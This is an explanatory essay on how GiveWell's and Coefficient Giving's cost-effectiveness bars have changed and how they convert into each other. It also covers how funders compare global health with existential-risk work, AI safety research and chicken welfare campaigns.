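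- GiveWell hired more people to look. GiveWell (2026) says that its research team grew from 38 to 85 in two years.
- GiveWell revised its models and its moral weights, so a programme at 6x in 2022 would not necessarily be at 6x today.
- The 2022 figure counts opportunities found and the 2026 figure counts grants. The 2026 grants also include three years of nets for Congo, so $1 billion overstates what GiveWell could fund every year.

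The extra staff are the best evidence for a decline. GiveWell found $900 million of programmes in 2022 with a much smaller team, so each researcher now seems to find less, as one would expect if the easiest programmes were found first. But the team is also doing different work. In 2022 about three-quarters of GiveWell's spending went to programmes it had recommended for a long time, such as nets and deworming. In 2025 about three-quarters of its grant money, $309 million, went to programmes outside its top charities. New kinds of programme take longer to investigate, but expanding the ones that work may take much less staff time.

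The commitments for 2027 will be a harder test. If GiveWell spends the malaria money evenly over two years, Coefficient alone will provide about $2.5 billion in 2027. In November 2022, cutting the bar by 40%, from 10x to 6x, added 50% to the money GiveWell could use. If that pattern continued from $1 billion at 6x, GiveWell could spend $1.5 billion at 3.6x and $2.25 billion at about 2.2x. A bar of 2.2x would be below GiveWell's estimate for GiveDirectly, which is three to four times the benchmark, so GiveWell would do better to fund cash transfers. As long as GiveDirectly can absorb more money at that level, GiveWell has no good reason to lower the bar below it.

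This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. It rests on two points, and GiveWell has investigated programmes below its bar much less carefully than those above it. When it raised the bar in 2022, it said it would probably pause investigations of programmes clearly below 10x, so the $300 million it found between 6x and 10x is probably an undercount. Berger and Favaloro also argue that returns on GiveWell's kind of programme fall slowly as funding grows. A malaria net charity with another $10 million can often move to a new area with only slightly less malaria, while a research charity may struggle to find anyone suitable to hire.

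Against Malaria Foundation, the biggest mosquito-net charity, estimates in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that it could spend $4–5 billion of new funding over six years, or roughly $670–830 million a year. The foundation has an interest in this estimate because it would receive the money, and being able to spend the money is a lower standard than being able to spend it at 6x.

GiveWell is also working with the Global Fund to build the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a new way to fund malaria programmes. It will focus on a few countries with a lot of malaria, and Reid says it will support only programmes that clear GiveWell's bar. The Global Fund (2026) expected its board to approve the first investment, of nearly $55 million, in mid-December. That is less than 3% of the $2 billion that Coefficient has set aside for malaria.

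## How the bar is used to compare causes

GiveWell's bar is an estimate of how much good the next dollar does in global health, so funders also use it as the return that other causes have to beat. The argument assumes that this estimate is right, that someone can estimate in the same units how much good the next dollar does in another cause, and that returns in each cause fall as its funding grows. If all three hold, a funder who wants to do the most good should move money to the cause with the higher return until the returns are equal, because until then each dollar moved does more good.

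*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa with childhood cancer. In 2019, malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers killed about 7,400 people under 20 in all high-income countries. Preventing malaria also costs far less per child than treating cancer. A funder who followed this argument would start paying for cancer treatment only when another dollar spent on malaria would save no more children than a dollar spent on cancer.

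The first premise is roughly true. The true value of a programme at the bar could easily be half or double GiveWell's estimate. That uncertainty matters if the other cause is estimated to be 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but hardly at all if the estimate is 500 times.

The third premise is plausible, but the speed of the decline determines how much money should move. In *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, Favaloro and Berger (2021) assumed that GiveWell's programmes lose 23% of their marginal value each time funding doubles. They expected research and advocacy to lose closer to half. On those assumptions, a funder that halves its bar could spend about six times as much on GiveWell's programmes but only twice as much on research. GiveWell's figures from November 2022 imply a much steeper decline, so six times is probably too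 high.

The second premise causes most of the trouble, and Coefficient Giving has tested it more openly than most funders.

### Coefficient Giving's unit and bar

On Coefficient's scale, 1x is the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The scale treats a 1% raise as equally valuable to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year. Oehlsen gives the value of raising w people's incomes by a proportion z for y years as

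$50,000 × w × ln(1 + z) × y

Doubling one person's income for a year is therefore worth $50,000 × ln 2, or about $35,000. Coefficient values a year of healthy life at $100,000. A programme that buys a healthy year for $100 scores 1,000x, and one that buys it for $50 scores 2,000x.

| Date | Coefficient's bar | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | The estimated value of cash transfers to the very poor |
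| 2019 | about 1,000x, tentatively | GiveWell's unfunded programmes looked 5 to 15 times as good as cash |
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | More assets, and a higher value for health |
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | Assets fell by about 40% |
| October 2023 | just over 2,000x | Fewer assets, more money for catastrophic risks, better opportunities in new areas |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | Assets recovered, but new areas kept absorbing money at high returns |
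| July 2026 | about 1,000x | Coefficient expected much more money in future |

The original 100x came from comparing incomes. In 2019, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) calculated that $34,000 could double one American's income for a year or, after overheads, the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients.

Coefficient's bar fell by about 20% in practice between 2019 and 2021, although the number stayed at 1,000x. In 2021 Coefficient doubled its value for a healthy year from $50,000 to $100,000. This raised the score of a typical mix of GiveWell programmes by a quarter, so programmes that would have failed before could now pass. Favaloro and Berger also warned that they weren't confident the bar was right to within a factor of two, and every change since 2021 has been about that size or smaller.

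Coefficient applies its bar more loosely than GiveWell does. The bar mostly influences whether Coefficient starts a new programme and how large that programme's budget is, so some individual grants fall below the bar. Berger and Oehlsen said in October 2023 that about three-quarters of the in-house spending they projected for 2024 would come from budgets they had already promised to programme officers.

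### Converting one bar into the other

In December 2025 Coefficient equated 9x on GiveWell's scale with about 2,000x on its own. The two organisations' published figures reproduce this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| One doubling of income on Coefficient's scale | $34,700 |
| × GiveWell's old benchmark, 0.003355 doublings per dollar | 116x |
| × 1.1925 for the extra weight on health | 139x |
| × 1.6 for differences in method | 222x |
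| × 9 | about 2,000x |

Coefficient gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does. It values a healthy year at 2.9 doublings of income, and GiveWell values it at 2.3. Health accounts for about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, so using Coefficient's weight for health multiplies the grants' average value by 1 + 0.77 × 0.25 = 1.1925.

In 2023 Coefficient had assumed a health share of 50% and a method factor of only 1.18. Updating both made GiveWell's programmes look 44% better:

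(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1.1925 ÷ 1.125) ≈ 1.44

Most of the increase comes from the method factor, which Coefficient calls a "fudge factor". The two organisations had assessed samples of each other's grants and nearly agreed about GiveWell's, which Coefficient rated 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient's own grants include more policy work and research, where a few big successes have to make up for many failures. Coefficient rated these 1.27 times as highly as GiveWell did in 2022, and about three times as highly in a new sample in 2025.

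Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to its own researchers and GiveWell's and settled on a factor of 1.6, which makes GiveWell's 6x bar worth about 1,330x. Coefficient's own bar in July 2026 was 1,000x, and it cited this gap as its most important reason for directing so much of its extra spending to GiveWell. But where the next dollar should go depends on which researchers Coefficient trusts. Trusting only its own would lower the factor to about 1.11 and make GiveWell's bar worth roughly 920x, below Coefficient's bar, while trusting only GiveWell's would raise the factor to about 3 and make the bar worth roughly 2,500x.

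GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons. It told Coefficient Giving that estimates for speculative work are poor guides for choosing between approaches because they depend heavily on assumptions that are very hard to determine.

Some evidence supports GiveWell's caution. In 2019 Open Philanthropy reviewed rough estimates for 33 of its larger grants. All 33 reached 100x, its bar when it made the grants, but only eight reached 1,000x. It thought the estimates were probably too high, because programme officers made them for grants they already wanted to recommend.

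Even honest errors tend to favour speculative causes. A funder that picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick ones that are too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. GiveWell admits in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its corrections for this are right. A commenter on the forum discussion of that document replied that the curse does little harm if a funder only needs the right ranking and the gaps between the best programmes and the rest are larger than the errors. That may be true among malaria programmes, but it is less likely when one cause has much noisier estimates than another, because more of the apparent winners will come from the noisier cause.

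### Existential risk

No cause within global health can use large sums at many times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness. Favaloro and Berger calculated that, at GiveWell's 2021 cost per death prevented, preventing all five million yearly deaths of children under five would cost $20–35 billion a year. A programme that spent $3 billion a year and was ten times as cost-effective would have to do about as much good as preventing all those deaths.

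This limit does not apply to existential risks, because they threaten everyone. These are risks of human extinction or other catastrophes that would permanently ruin humanity's future, including some that advanced AI might cause.

Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued in a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that cutting existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, even if future generations count for nothing. One percent of 8 billion people is 80 million, so his threshold implies about $2,900 per life saved. GiveWell's 2025 grants cost about $5,000 per life on average, which would raise the threshold to $400 billion.

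Todd thought the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, but the next might cost $100 billion or more. He expected funders to spend at least tens of billions on these risks over the next few decades. He conceded that, after that much spending, someone who cares only about people alive today could easily prefer to fund malaria nets.

Another commenter got a much worse result for biosecurity. One paper estimates that $250 billion would reduce the existential risk from biological threats by 1%. If that is 1% of a 3% risk, the money would save 2.4 million expected lives at about $104,000 each, roughly twenty times GiveWell's average cost per life saved.

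The post used $125 to $1,250 per life, which came from a proposal to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point cut in existential risk. A third commenter pointed out that this is what the proposal thinks funders should be willing to pay. It isn't evidence that anyone can deliver a cut at that price.

### Illustration: the break-even price of a small cut in extinction risk

Suppose that each of 8 billion people has 40 healthy years left, and count nobody born later. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points then saves

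8 billion × 40 × 0.0001 = 32 million healthy years

At a bar of 1,000x, or $100 per healthy year, this is worth $3.2 billion. At 2,000x, or $50 per healthy year, it is worth $1.6 billion. The table shows the results if $1 billion buys more or less risk reduction.

| Cut in risk for $1 billion | Cost per healthy year | Multiple | Clears 2,000x? | Clears 1,000x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $3 | 32,000x | Yes | Yes |
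| 0.01 points | $31 | 3,200x | Yes | Yes |
| 0.001 points | $313 | 320x | No | No |

Halving the bar changes the result only for projects that cost between $1.6 billion and $3.2 billion per 0.01-point cut in risk. A tenfold disagreement about how much risk the money removes matters far more, and disagreements in this field are often larger.

The assumption of 40 years may be generous, because if the danger is spread over a century, many people alive today would die of other causes first. Counting future generations, however, could raise the break-even price enormously.

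In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written some years before it was published, NunoSempere (2026) estimated the cost of reducing existential risk through AI safety research. He assumed that the field employed 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and had worked for three to seven years, and that together they had reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. This gave a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01-percentage-point reduction.

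That whole range is below the lower break-even price of $1.6 billion, so AI safety research would beat both bars. But this assumes that the field has reduced risk by at least 0.01 points. NunoSempere accepts that it may have done harm instead, for example by alerting less scrupulous people to how powerful AI could be. His figure is also an average over past work, and the next dollar probably reduces risk by less. If it reduces risk by a tenth as much, the upper end of the range rises to $12.5 billion, far above break-even.

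NunoSempere also distinguishes what a risk reduction is worth from what a funder should pay for it. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that because excellent ones cost less than $500. The break-even price helps a donor choose between global health and existential risk, but a donor who has already chosen existential risk should look for the cheapest reduction available. He suggests that funders should eagerly accept a 0.01-point cut in risk for about $5.4 million.

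Better evidence on the value of AI safety work will be hard to get. Claire Zabel, commenting on *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* in September 2025, noted that lines of AI safety research can go out of fashion within a few years, so estimates of their value quickly become outdated. GiveWell can use slower evidence, including a study that took eight years from start to publication. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* disputed the claim that GiveWell would probably fund only AI safety groups if it wanted to save as many lives as possible. The commenter argued that estimates are already unreliable for global health charities, which get much clearer feedback on their work.

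### Animal welfare

Comparisons with farm animal causes depend most on moral weights. A commenter on Berger and Oehlsen's post estimated that campaigns to make companies treat chickens better increase welfare 1,710 times as cost-effectively as GiveWell's top charities. Stephen Clare and Aidan Goth, then at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimated that the campaigns were 926 times as cost-effective as Against Malaria Foundation.

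The figure of 1,710 relies on an estimate by the research group Rethink Priorities that the gap between a chicken's best and worst possible lives is about a third of the gap for a human. The group's 5th and 95th percentile estimates give 10 and 4,480 times instead. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy guessed in 2018 that a year of a chicken's life was worth between 0.00005 and 10 human years. The commenter calculated that this range would put the campaigns anywhere from half as good as GiveWell's charities to 100,000 times as good.

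Whether GiveWell's bar is 10x or 6x matters little compared with that range. The middle estimates favor the chicken campaigns at either bar, but someone who thinks chickens don't matter morally shouldn't prefer either campaign, whatever it costs.

The commenter's estimates also assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and they are of little use for judging very large budgets. The Humane League, one of the best-known groups running such campaigns, had room for only about $5 million a year in additional funding in 2022 and 2023, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. Giving animals this much weight would also change the estimates for GiveWell's charities, because people who survive malaria go on to eat meat. The commenter's rough adjustment for this was −22%, but the effect could be much larger.

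### Why Coefficient keeps separate budgets

Coefficient divides its money between several plausible sets of values, an approach called worldview diversification, instead of giving everything to the one with the highest estimate. It does not put animals or the far future on the same scale as global health. Oehlsen describes a related rule: if an opportunity would do an exceptional amount of good by one worldview's standards, at only a modest loss by another's, the funder should take it. Coefficient can therefore fund chicken campaigns without deciding how many chickens count as much as one child.

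The policy protects the budget from a single disputed number, such as a chicken's moral weight, but it means accepting a large loss if that number is right. Some commenters want Coefficient to use explicit exchange rates between causes instead. Plant (2022) points out in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* that even within human welfare, the scale in practice covers only two outcomes, higher income and extra years of life.

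Coefficient's bar rose in 2023 partly because Coefficient planned to spend less on global health than it had expected, as it reconsidered how much to spend on catastrophic risks. A smaller health budget raises the bar by itself, so it would be circular to use the higher bar as evidence that Coefficient divided its money correctly between the two budgets.

Coefficient's leaders disagree about how much to diversify. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants are worth a little extra because they balance Coefficient's riskier ones. Reid thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for that benefit.

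When a funder's budget is growing, giving more to one cause doesn't necessarily mean giving less to another. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva objected to the $1 billion that Coefficient committed to GiveWell for 2026, arguing that AI, biosecurity and several other causes offered better returns over ten years. Others replied that Coefficient was increasing its budgets in every area, so the money might not have come at those causes' expense. Dalva said this made him much less opposed to the commitment.

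### AI and the case for spending sooner

The equal-returns argument also applies across time, so a funder should spend more now if a dollar will do less good later. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures expect advanced AI, if the world handles it safely, to make everyone much richer and reduce the need for global health funding. In July 2026 Coefficient called this a secondary reason to spend its health money faster. The reason is stronger if such AI is more likely or will come sooner, and Berger and Reid disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Coefficient is also spending more on AI risk because of the same expectation, so it doesn't clearly favour malaria nets over AI safety.

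AI also affects the supply of new money that Coefficient expects. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links a possible $40 billion a year to two stock-market listings. Some of the gains from Coefficient's AI and biosecurity investments will pay for mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

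A lower bar is easier for other causes to beat. In *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, Jack Lewars argues that donors now have a better chance of finding something more cost-effective elsewhere, especially if they will consider other causes. He discloses that he runs a fund and an advisory firm that would benefit if donors agreed. His argument works for causes that the new money hasn't reached, but it is weaker for the other areas of global health that Coefficient funds, because Coefficient lowered its bar there too. Coefficient says its extra funding shouldn't change how donors choose between GiveWell and those areas.
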